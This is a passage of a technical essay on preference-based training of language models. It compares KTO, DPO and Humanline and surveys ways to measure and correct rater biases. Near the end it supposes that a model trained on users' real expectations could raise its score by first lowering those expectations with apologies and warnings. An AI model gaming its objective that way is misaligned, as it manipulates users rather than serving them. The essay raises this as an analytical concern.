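With equal weights, a simple majority is enough. If a developer set λ_U to 2.25 times λ_D to copy human loss aversion, an answer would need 69% approval. At the other end of the recommended range, with λ_D at 1.5 times λ_U, it would need only 40%. Choosing the weights is therefore a policy decision about how much approval an answer needs. Developers can't work out the right ratio from the labels, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down shows which side of the rater's reference point an answer fell on, not how strongly the rater felt about it.

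Prospect theory's λ applies only below the reference point, but KTO assigns its weights by label. A desirable answer has the weight λ_D whether its reward is above or below z₀. At the start of training, every reward and z₀ are zero, so there are no gains or losses, but doubling λ_U still doubles the gradient that pushes down the probability of every undesirable answer.

The two meanings coincide only if training eventually puts all desirable answers above z₀ and all undesirable ones below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this and suggest that future versions could give a desirable answer more weight while it is below z₀. They also write that the value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

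KTO and DPO also handle disagreement between raters differently. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and β is 0.1. The best model under DPO multiplies the original odds of A against B by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If the original model was 100 times more likely to write B, the trained model will still be more likely to write B. KTO, with equal weights, moves the model towards A at each update. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage of KTO when feedback is contradictory, but they prove only the direction of an update, not where training ends. DPO's behaviour also has a rationale, because its penalty for drifting is meant to stop weak evidence from outweighing the original model's probabilities.

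### An explanation without psychology

If z₀ isn't a rater's expectation, its benefit needs another explanation. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, offer one that uses only the mathematics of classification. Suppose that a developer trains a classifier to tell good answers from bad ones, using the implied reward (here including the factor β) as its score. They prove that the classifier's loss on a pair is always larger than DPO's:

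$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) \;<\; -\log \sigma(r_w) - \log \sigma(-r_l)$$

Reducing the right-hand side therefore lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss, even though the classifier never compares two answers directly. This would explain why thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can substitute for preference pairs.

The ceiling is sometimes too high to be useful. If the good answer has a reward of 12 and the bad one has 8, DPO's loss is only 0.02 because the good answer is well ahead. The classifier's loss is 8.0 because it treats any reward above zero as a sign of a good answer, and the bad answer's reward is far above zero. Subtracting 10 from both rewards reduces the classifier's loss to 0.25. Jung and colleagues show that the best amount to subtract is the midpoint between the two rewards. In practice, they use the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad answers.

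That midpoint is a reference point, but it sets the boundary between good and bad using the rewards of the two groups of answers, not anyone's feelings. Unlike z₀, it can be negative. If training had lowered the average rewards to −4 for good answers and −20 for bad ones, the midpoint would be −12, and the typical good answer would be above it. KTO's reference point, z₀, can't go below zero, so the same good answer would count as a loss.

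Jung and colleagues found that on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO did. Adding the midpoint to a plain classifier markedly improved its results on both datasets, and the classifier with the midpoint beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. Their full method also reweights examples by topic. A chatbot that writes well but codes badly will get thumbs-up mostly on writing and thumbs-down mostly on code, so a classifier could otherwise learn to detect the topic instead of the quality.

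*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reaches a similar result by applying KTO to a simple yes-or-no classifier, which gives something close to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with an adjustable reference point and two weights. The resemblance is limited, since *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) compared methods algebraically and found that KTO, unlike several others, could not be reduced to a common standard form.

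### Later comparisons with DPO

Newer tests do not show a consistent advantage for KTO. Li did about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models, using the same code and data. At 1.5 billion parameters, KTO averaged 50.5% on GSM8K over five runs and DPO 49.8%, a difference well within chance. None of the 19 alternatives to DPO significantly outperformed it. At 7 billion parameters, KTO scored 80.2% and DPO 83.9%, but Li gave no estimate of the variation between runs at that size.

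Li's preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at mathematics problems, so they contain no rater's reference point for KTO to capture. Li also gave KTO and DPO the same learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate for KTO that is 2 to 10 times higher than for DPO, because distances from z₀ tend to be small. KTO might have done better with a higher rate, although in 2024 it matched DPO using DPO's rate.

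In one experiment in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then asked it to summarise news articles. They used a model to judge its summaries against human-written ones.

| Data for the initial imitation stage | DPO's win rate on news | KTO's win rate on news |
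|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts only | 38.3% | 51.1% |
| Reddit posts and news articles | 68.5% | 55.4% |

KTO led by 13 points in the first case and trailed by 13 in the second. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how developers adapt a model to new material often matters more than the choice of loss.

Average scores can also exaggerate a difference. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), KTO came tenth of eleven methods on a conversation test marked out of 10. It averaged 8.78 over four models, against 9.05 for DPO. Nearly all of the gap comes from one model, on which KTO scored 7.9 and DPO 8.9. On the other three, their scores were equal or 0.1 apart. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also ranks KTO below its own new method, and points out that KTO benefits from additional settings to tune.

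One critique concerns the flat ends of KTO's curve. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) reports that KTO's performance deteriorated in an experiment, and suggests this happened because early updates can make good answers less likely before training has reached them. By the time training reaches them, their rewards may be far below z₀, where the gradient is close to zero. With β = 0.1 and a reward 40 below z₀, KTO's gradient is 7% of its maximum, while the gradient of log σ would still be 98% of its own maximum.

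This explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with the 2024 results, in which replacing σ with log σ lowered scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH. Both findings could be true if the flat ends protect against wrong labels in noisy data but waste good examples in clean data. A developer could test this by adding known proportions of false labels to one dataset and training with both curves. The test would measure the effect of errors in the data, whatever their source, rather than people's attitudes to gains and losses.

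### Humanline and distorted probabilities

KTO leaves out the other half of prospect theory, which says that people distort probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues set it aside in 2024 because people don't see the full range of answers a model might give. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, bring it back. Prospect theory describes the distortion with the function

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

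where a is the true probability of an outcome at least as extreme as a given one. At γ = 1 there is no distortion. At γ = 0.6, a 1% chance of the most extreme outcome counts as 5.8%, and a 50% chance as 42%. People therefore give too much weight to rare extremes and too little to typical results.

Liu and colleagues use this to explain why *online* methods, in which the model writes new answers throughout training, usually outperform *offline* methods, which use a fixed set of answers. They argue that training works best on answers drawn in the proportions that people perceive, and that a model's fresh answers come closer to those proportions than old answers from other models do. They also prove that the clipping in PPO is a limiting case of a sampling procedure based on the distortion.

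The proof shows that one can derive clipping from prospect theory, but not that this is why clipping works. Its inventors introduced it to keep training stable, and that could still be why it works.

Liu and colleagues use the theory to derive two changes that developers can make to DPO, KTO or GRPO. GRPO, a relative of PPO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt.

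- *Syncing* replaces the frozen copy π_ref, every few steps, with the version of the model from one step earlier. The reference point then moves along with the model.
- *Clipping* limits the probability ratio of each token to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss.

They tested these changes on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using a reward model to score the training answers and GPT-4.1 to judge the results. Ordinary online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times higher than offline training. With the two changes, all three offline methods matched their online versions, and offline GRPO trained more than six times faster than online GRPO. On mathematics problems, a smaller model reached 59.3% accuracy, the same as with online training, while collecting new answers 64 times less often.

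Good data was still necessary, as results were significantly worse when the team trained on the quarter of answers with the lowest probability under the original model. Syncing accounted for most of the improvement, but clipping was also needed to close the gap completely.

The speed gains are useful whatever their cause, but the evidence linking them to human perception is weak. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of texts in the same way as the probabilities of monetary outcomes, but say there is "no guarantee" of this. Humans did not rate any answers in the main instruction-following experiment, and the reward in the mathematics experiment depended on correctness and formatting.

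The team also chose the settings by trial and error, picking the clipping limits that worked best rather than calculating them from anyone's γ. For instruction following, they synced π_ref at every step. On mathematics this made training collapse, but syncing every 12 to 24 steps worked. They justify syncing on the grounds that the standard for judging a model changes as the model does. Raters' standards may well change, but the rate doesn't depend on whether the task is mathematics or on what keeps an optimiser stable.

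To test this directly, researchers could show raters a sample of a model's answers to one prompt, ask how often they expect very good and very bad answers, and compare the estimates with the true frequencies. They could then train one model with the measured distortion, one with none and one with the opposite distortion, keeping the strength of clipping the same. If human judges did not prefer the model trained with the measured distortion, Humanline would still be a faster way to train, but prospect theory would not explain why.

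## How can the biases be measured and corrected?

KTO and Humanline use function shapes from prospect theory without measuring any rater's bias. To correct a bias, a developer first has to measure it, which is easiest while collecting the verdicts. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that this collection is partly survey research, and that current practice falls short of that field's standards. For example, developers do not adequately define whose opinions they are sampling or check that their questions measure what they should.

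Some checks take almost no effort, but they detect only the effects of things a developer can vary without changing the answers. To correct a bias towards a feature of the answers themselves, the developer has to make an assumption about what raters really want.

### Checks during collection

| Safeguard | What it exposes or changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement of the two answers | An average preference for one side | Almost nothing, if the developer records the placement |
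| A separate random queue for each rater | The influence of earlier items | Almost nothing |
| Flipped duplicates, which show a pair again in the opposite order | Verdicts that follow the position instead of the answer | One extra verdict per duplicate |
| Exact repeats | Ordinary inconsistency, and drift over a session | One extra verdict per repeat |
| Equivalent wordings of the question | Framing effects | Fewer verdicts for each wording, and work to make sure the wordings mean the same |
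| Rater training | Changes how raters reach verdicts | Paid time and fatigue, and raters may learn the developer's opinions |

Random placement needs the fewest verdicts to detect position bias. Suppose the better answer in every pair leads by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale and being on the left adds 0.4, roughly the upper limit in the human studies. The left-hand answer then wins 58% of the time, and about 320 independent verdicts give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Comparing consistency rates is far less efficient. Raters would choose the same winner twice in 61% of exact repeats and 59% of flipped duplicates, and a developer would need over 6,000 of each to detect that difference equally reliably.

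Flipped duplicates are more useful for cleaning individual labels. A developer can keep only the pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. If r is the better answer's lead and γ is the advantage of the left-hand place, the odds that a retained label is right are

$$\frac{\sigma(r+\gamma)\,\sigma(r-\gamma)}{\sigma(-r-\gamma)\,\sigma(-r+\gamma)} = e^{2r}$$

If raters judge each pair in both orders and the developer keeps only the pairs with matching verdicts, the position effect cancels out. With r and γ both at 1, 88% of the retained labels are right, compared with 69% of single verdicts in random order. But half the pairs get split verdicts, so the developer pays for four verdicts per retained label. The discarded pairs are mostly close ones, and raters who recognise a pair may repeat their earlier choice. For a large training set, adding a position term to the Bradley–Terry model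 is cheaper. Judging every pair twice makes more sense for a small test set.

Exact repeats provide a baseline for the other checks. Raters often change their verdict when they see an identical comparison again, so some reversals among flipped duplicates would occur even without a position effect.

To test whether a question's wording affects raters' choices, a developer can randomly assign one of two versions of the question to each comparison, leaving the prompt and answers unchanged. She would need nearly 1,500 judgments per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 60% to 65% in how often raters choose one kind of answer. If she finds a shift, she still has to decide which version measures what she wants to know.

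### Training raters and changing the question

Training raters can bring their judgments closer to the formula a developer uses to interpret them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a driving game instead of chatbot answers. A vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught participants these values, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. Because the researchers knew the values, they could study how people turned them into preferences.

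One possible rule for comparing two paths is to add up the points earned along each. Another, called regret, measures how far each path falls short of the best possible play. A path that collects a coin while heading away from the destination may win under the first rule but lose under the second. Regret is not a form of reference dependence in the basic game, though it sounds like one, because both paths start from the same place, so the best possible result is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison.

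Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards each rule in several ways.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards adding up points | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant total beside each path | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people the rule | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people the rule, then switched to a new game | 10 | Significant | None |
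| Reworded the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to add up points, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret they asked which showed "better decision-making". In another version of the game, with tunnels that led to random places, they tried a question meant to promote a third rule. It had no significant effect on people's use of that rule, but it did move them towards regret. A developer who rewords a question therefore needs to test the new wording.

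These groups were small, and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the results because they compared individual verdicts, of which each person gave about 50. Following a rule more closely also did not always help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues inferred the game's values less successfully from the verdicts of people who had learned to add up points than from the control group's. They attribute this to a limitation of that rule.

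For single chatbot answers, the rules mostly coincide. Their differences could matter more when raters judge a model's work over many steps. A developer might also train raters to judge against a written standard instead of the answers they are used to. This could reduce reference dependence, but the driving experiment did not test it. Training also makes raters' verdicts fit the developer's assumption, even if it is wrong.

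### Auditing for shifts in raters' state

Training may not help if working conditions change how raters judge. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for this problem. It hypothesizes that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support.

Suppose that a fraction f of verdicts come from raters in such a state, and that the state raises the chance of preferring one answer by δ. The chance in the pooled data is then

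$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

where p₀ is the chance without the shift. If a fifth of verdicts are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model would learn a lead of 0.12 for the more supportive answer. With β = 0.1, the best possible model under the usual training objective would then multiply the odds of that answer by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. More verdicts from the same workforce would not reduce the shift.

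Shared conditions also make the average shift, fδ, harder to estimate precisely. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change the average shift itself.

The most direct evidence would come from raters' records. An auditor could check whether verdicts drift within a session, change after distressing prompts or shift together among raters who share a workplace. She would have to account for changes in topic, guidelines and the models being compared. If the drift disappeared after these adjustments, the hypothesis would be weaker.

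Outsiders seldom have such records, so the framework also describes an audit of models' answers. The audit collects at least five answers to each of 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Software counts features such as validating phrases, early acknowledgment of emotion and referrals to professional help. The hypothesis predicts an unusual amount of validation on distressing topics but not on neutral ones, whereas training for a generally warm tone would raise validation on both.

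This pattern could have other causes, including a company's deliberate choices. The planned pilot study cannot rule them out because it compares three training stages of a single open model, Tülu 3, and GPT-4o rated the newly generated answers in that model's preference data. The pilot tests only whether the measurements work, and the framework has no data from raters yet. A controlled experiment could show some raters neutral material and others distressing material before they all judge the same pairs, but it would need ethical review.

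### Why verdicts alone cannot separate value from bias

All these checks vary something about the rater or the form. A bias towards a feature of the answer is harder to measure. Let r be what the rater would value on reflection and b the extra credit that an answer gets from her bias. The Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big([r_1+b_1] - [r_2+b_2]\big)$$

Verdicts determine only the difference between the two answers' sums of value and bias. If a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time, its sum is 1 point higher. Raters might value it 1 point more and have no bias, value the answers equally and have a bias of 1 point towards length, or value the long answer 1 point less and have a bias of 2 points. All three explanations predict the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts would not show which is right.

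A developer can swap the positions of two answers without changing their quality, then compare the verdicts to separate one answer's lead in quality from the effect of position. Developers can also compare verdicts under randomly assigned wordings, but this measures only the difference between the wordings' effects. Suppose confident answers get 1 point of undeserved credit under one wording and 1.5 under another. The developer can measure the 0.5-point difference but can't distinguish the 1 point common to both from quality.

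Randomising a feature of the answer helps only partly. A developer could rewrite answers in a more confident tone without changing the facts and measure how much the tone adds to their scores, but she would still have to decide whether tone is part of what makes an answer good. Similarly, if she told half the raters to expect excellent answers and half to expect poor ones, a gap between their verdicts would show reference dependence but not which group's verdicts she should use.

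Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because one possible planner always produces the observed behaviour, whatever the person wants.

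More observations don't solve the problem, since the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of how the person acts in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it either, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. Any sensible account of her goals also has an almost equally simple counterpart in which she has the opposite goals and always works against them. Their argument about simplicity is partly informal and depends on measuring simplicity with a "reasonable" programming language.

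The Bradley–Terry model with a rationality parameter has the same ambiguity. Reversing the sign of κ and of every score leaves κ(r₁ − r₂) unchanged, so the verdicts also fit a rater who reliably picks the answer she values less. Developers rule this out by assuming that κ is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they cannot be derived from observing behaviour. The assumption that κ is positive is easy to accept, but it is more debatable whether a preference for long answers is a mistake.

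### Learning a model of the bias

Researchers can replace some of these assumptions with known answers. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated agents that moved around a grid where some squares had positive or negative values. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. Each method inferred the values of the squares from an agent's behaviour. The paper then measured what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn if it relied on the inferred values.

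| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume random errors but no consistent bias | 79.7% |
| Learn the agent's way of planning from 7,000 tasks with known values | 89.5% |
| Learn planning and values together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The method in that row also predicted behaviour better than the others. For an agent that planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the method that started from a perfect planner. A method can therefore predict behaviour well without finding the right values. For the same reason, a reward model that predicts new verdicts accurately may have learned the raters' biases along with what they value.

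The neural network used to learn the bias only approximated the agents' planning, which reduced the reward it recovered. For an agent that planned perfectly, an exact planning model recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the method that learned from known values recovered 86.9%. This difference was about as large as the average gain from learning the bias instead of assuming random errors.

A developer could measure raters' biases with comparisons for which she already knows the better answer. She could estimate how much length or confidence misleads raters on those pairs and subtract the same amount from their judgments of other pairs. This works only if raters have the same bias on questions with and without a known answer. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption across their tasks, and call it a strong one.

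*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated agents with eight departures from perfect rationality, including a form of loss aversion. Assuming that the agents made only random errors could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping one's initial guess about their goals. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than assuming random errors. A developer may therefore not need to know the exact strength of loss aversion (λ), as long as loss aversion is the bias at work.

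Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the observer models it correctly. In one simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged into traffic in the same way however much she cared about speed. A short-sighted driver tried to overtake only when speed mattered a lot to her, so her behaviour revealed more about what she wanted. In small random decision problems, seven of the eight biases could, at some strength, make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. Loss aversion was the exception.

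This exception is weak evidence about the effect of λ alone. The simulated agents multiplied losses by a constant, but they also valued a gain of r at log(1 + r), which gave less weight to differences between large rewards. Their reference point was always zero, so Chan and colleagues did not test a moving reference point, which is the main difficulty with raters.

### Lowering κ for suspect verdicts

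Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as a judge to decide which verdicts to trust. The judge sees the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter for that verdict is then

$$\kappa = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

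The threshold θ is the value of D at which κ is one half, and k controls how sharply κ changes around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a verdict with D = 0.8 gets κ = 0.05 and one with D = 0.2 gets κ = 0.95. In their larger experiment, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, which makes the change more abrupt. They train the reward model by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(\kappa\,[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)]\big)$$

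At the start of training, when the two scores are about equal, a verdict with κ = 0.95 has 20 times as much influence as one with κ = 0.05.

The judge rates the chosen answer as well as the question, because someone who answers correctly when a question can mislead people gives especially useful feedback. In a small test, a version that considered only whether the question was likely to cause bias was no better than a fixed κ. It gave right and wrong choices on the same question the same weight, so the majority's choice still determined the result.

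Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal cognitive biases. In a famous question of this kind, people read a description of a politically active woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second option, even though it cannot be more likely. The larger dataset, CogBias, had about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers created three preference pairs that favored the biased answer and one that favored the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train a language model.

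| Model | Correct answers on CogBias |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with κ fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| Trained with κ set by the judge | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of κ did no better than 1. If three labels for a question favor the biased answer and one favors the correct answer, the best-fitting lead for the correct answer is log(1/3)/κ. This is −1.1 at κ = 1 and negative for every positive κ, so a different fixed κ changes the size of the gap but leaves the biased answer ahead. If the correctly labeled pair instead has κ = 0.95 and the three biased pairs have κ = 0.05, the correct answer ends about 2.6 points ahead.

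The method also worked with other proportions of biased labels. Accuracy was 82.7% when biased and correct labels were equally common, and 53.5% when biased labels outnumbered correct ones 5 to 1. At a ratio of 3 to 1, a second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. The first model's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, hardly changed. On the smaller dataset, BRU, the trained model got 49.2% right, compared with about 10% for models trained with a fixed κ. Its improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant, because the test had only 21 questions.

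These results show the method can recover right answers from mostly wrong labels, but the researchers created the labels. Real raters don't make the same error on exactly three quarters of verdicts, and chatbot answers often have no agreed right answer. Every question here also kept one correct label for the method to amplify, whereas most preference datasets have only one verdict per pair.

Success depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the language model's accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed κ. For the four it recognised with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that a poor judge did not make results worse, but accuracy with a fixed κ was already close to zero and could hardly have fallen. They also tested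 the judge's tolerance for noise by recalculating κ, without training new models on the noisy values.

The CogBias judge also needed labelled examples. The researchers used 20 for each bias to find the biases it consistently misjudged, and reversed its scores for those. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct from biased answers. Developers would need similar examples for their own data, which may be hard to get for matters of taste.

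Lowering κ can't reverse a bias that every rater shares. Since κ is always positive, each biased verdict still raises the score of the answer the bias favors, only more slowly. If no rater chooses the better answer, the method has no correct verdict to amplify for that question and has to rely on what the reward model learns from other questions.

The method can also overcorrect. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a bias towards length makes the longer one win 73% of the time. If the judge gives κ = 0.05 to choices of the longer answer and κ = 0.95 to choices of the shorter, the best-fitting scores put the shorter answer about 2.7 points ahead, when the two should tie. Horter and colleagues did not face this problem because one answer in each of their pairs was correct. They do acknowledge that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism. The method is also unsuited to position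 and sequence effects unless the judge knows where the answers appeared and what the rater saw earlier.

### Correcting values for loss aversion

A developer who knows the size and direction of a bias can subtract it from the affected verdicts instead of giving them less weight. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) applies this idea to utilities, the numbers that decision analysts use to represent how much people value different outcomes.

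Analysts often measure utilities with a *standard gamble*. In medicine, a person might compare living with an illness for certain with a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise causes death. The analyst varies p until the person finds the two options equally attractive. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, then under standard theory p is the utility of living with the illness.

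Loss aversion distorts this number. Suppose the person's reference point is life with the illness, which has a true utility of u. The treatment then offers a gain of 1 − u or a loss of u. Ignoring any distortion of probabilities, she is indifferent when

$$p(1-u) = \lambda(1-p)u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{p}{p+\lambda(1-p)}$$

If she demands a 90% chance of full health, the uncorrected utility is 0.90. With λ = 2.25 the corrected value is 0.80, and with λ = 1.31 it is 0.87. This example is simplified, since Bleichrodt and colleagues correct for distorted probabilities as well as loss aversion, using parameters based on prospect theory research.

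They tested their correction by comparing two ways of obtaining utilities. In one, participants state the probability that makes a gamble as good as a sure outcome. In the other, they state the sure outcome that is as good as a given gamble. The two methods should give the same utilities but consistently give different ones, and in the experiment the correction removed the difference. A developer could use a similar test with raters. If she has correctly adjusted for their reference points, single ratings and comparisons of the same answers should agree more closely.

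Agreement between methods is only partial evidence that they are unbiased, since both could share a bias. In the health study *Testing the internal consistency of the standard gamble*, people gave significantly higher values when the question described the chance of a treatment failing rather than the chance of it succeeding. Their answers were about equally inconsistent under both wordings, possibly because comparing a sure outcome with a gamble causes loss aversion however the question is worded. If so, neutral wording would not be enough to remove the bias.

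Applying such a correction to raters is harder because their reference points are uncertain. Suppose a rater expects an answer of quality 9, gets a 7, and reports a value of −4.5. Dividing by λ = 2.25 gives the true shortfall of 2. But if her own λ is 1.31, she reports −2.62, and the same correction gives a shortfall of 1.16 and a quality of about 7.8. The error would be larger if the developer also misjudged her expectation. An average λ would push the correction in the wrong direction for loss-tolerant people, who made up about half of a representative American sample in one study. This correction also can't be applied to a thumbs-down, because it has no numerical value to divide.

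Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their correction only when the analyst cannot resolve the bias in an interactive session with the person. A developer could show a rater her conflicting verdicts and ask which one she stands by. This would be too slow for a whole training set, but the developer could do it for a small sample and compare the raters' answers with the results of an automatic correction.

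## Should a preference loss correct these effects or model them?

Bleichrodt and colleagues used a curve from prospect theory to model loss aversion so that they could remove it from people's answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues built a version of the same curve into KTO's training objective, with the aim of serving people who are loss averse. Better estimates of λ can't settle which aim is right, because the disagreement is about whether a person's disappointment should count.

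### Two uses of the same curve

Let q be the quality of an answer, e the quality the user expected, and v the value function with loss aversion. A developer can assume that users' judgments depend on v(q − e), infer q from them, and train the model to raise q. Alternatively, she can include the user's felt gains and losses in the training objective.

Economists have not agreed on which approach is right. According to Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, the literature has left open whether reference dependence is a bias or a preference that deserves respect. They therefore include the ethical judgement in their analysis as a parameter. The same device works for answers:

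$$U = q + w\,v(q-e)$$

At w = 0, felt gains and losses are errors and only quality counts. At w = 1, they count in full.

The value of w can change which answer is best when the model is uncertain how good an answer will be. If the model knows how good each answer will be and the user's expectation is fixed, the same answer is best at any w, because U always rises with q. For an uncertain case, suppose a user expects a 6. A cautious answer is sure to be a 6, while an ambitious one is equally likely to be a 9 or a 4, for an average of 6.5. With λ = 2.25 and a linear value function, the felt part of the ambitious answer is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 2 = −0.75. Its total score therefore falls from 6.5 at w = 0 to 5.75 at w = 1, while the cautious answer scores 6 throughout, so the cautious answer is better once w exceeds 2/3.

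With Brown and colleagues' λ of 1.955, the ambitious answer narrowly wins even at w = 1. In this example, the ethical question affects the choice only if λ is above 2. Under prospect theory itself, only gains and losses count, so the cautious answer wins whenever λ is above 1.5.

### The case for correcting verdicts

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues for correction. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that raters endorse, but people sometimes make decisions that they would reject on deeper reflection. For example, raters may favour long answers because informative answers happen to be longer, because they simply like length, or because they fall back on it when they are tired or can't evaluate the content. Only the first reason relates to quality. The paper recommends avoiding situations that produce extreme bias, or "inverting" a model of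 human behaviour to infer what the rater wanted. It also warns that new biases may become relevant as answers get harder to judge.

Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which a bias can hide, and they list greater sensitivity to losses among the distortions. They also argue that mental shortcuts let people decide quickly but less accurately. Language models don't have the same limits of time and attention, so they don't need to inherit these shortcuts.

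That argument is convincing for a rater who picks the longer answer to avoid reading both, but it is weaker for loss aversion, since being bothered by a disappointment doesn't obviously save anyone time. The appeal to reflection also assumes that people who reflect will settle on one answer. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents kept their conflicting answers to the disease problem even after rereading it.

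### The case for building them in

The argument for modelling these effects is that if a bad answer upsets users more than an equally good one pleases them, a model that ignores this asymmetry will serve them worse than it could. Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted KTO to maximise the value of answers to people directly, instead of the likelihood of their recorded preferences. They prove that scores which predict the same preferences can imply different values. For example, if the reference point stays fixed, adding 10 to the scores of both answers in a pair leaves the predicted preference unchanged, but it can turn two losses into two gains.

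They suggest that this may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. But the human comparison was so small that the difference could be due to chance. Even a reliable lead would not show that modelling expectations had helped, because KTO's reference point isn't a user's expectation.

If the objective included users' real expectations, a model could improve its score by first lowering those expectations, for example with apologies and warnings. This would work because the same answer disappoints a user who expects a 9 and pleases one who expects a 5.

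Reck and Seibold found a similar implication in pension policy. Many German workers retire exactly at the official "normal" age, which seems to act as their reference point. In a simple model of loss aversion, raising that age by a year improves welfare whether reference dependence is a legitimate preference or a bias. If it is a preference, workers benefit because they compare their years of leisure with a lower standard. If it is a bias, they benefit because the reform discourages them from retiring too early. Large financial rewards for retiring later, however, help if reference dependence is a bias but can reduce welfare if it is a legitimate preference.

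The simple model implies that governments should set the normal retirement age as high as possible. Reck and Seibold give several reasons to resist this, including that workers may have a reference point for consumption as well as for leisure. A chatbot developer could close the loophole by fixing e at what users expected before the conversation began, but she would then be deciding which of their expectations deserve respect.

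### Is there a preference to recover?

Both positions require a stable preference, or at least a stable quality q, to underlie the verdict. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who ran the experiments on bets with Sarah Lichtenstein, later argued that people often construct a preference while they are answering. If so, there may be no preference left once a developer removes the effects of the question.

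*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) makes this case against economists who try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without errors in reasoning. In one of its examples, from Kahneman and colleagues' work on mugs, students who had just received a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Everyone could leave with either a mug or cash, so only the description of the choice differed. A gap that large seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

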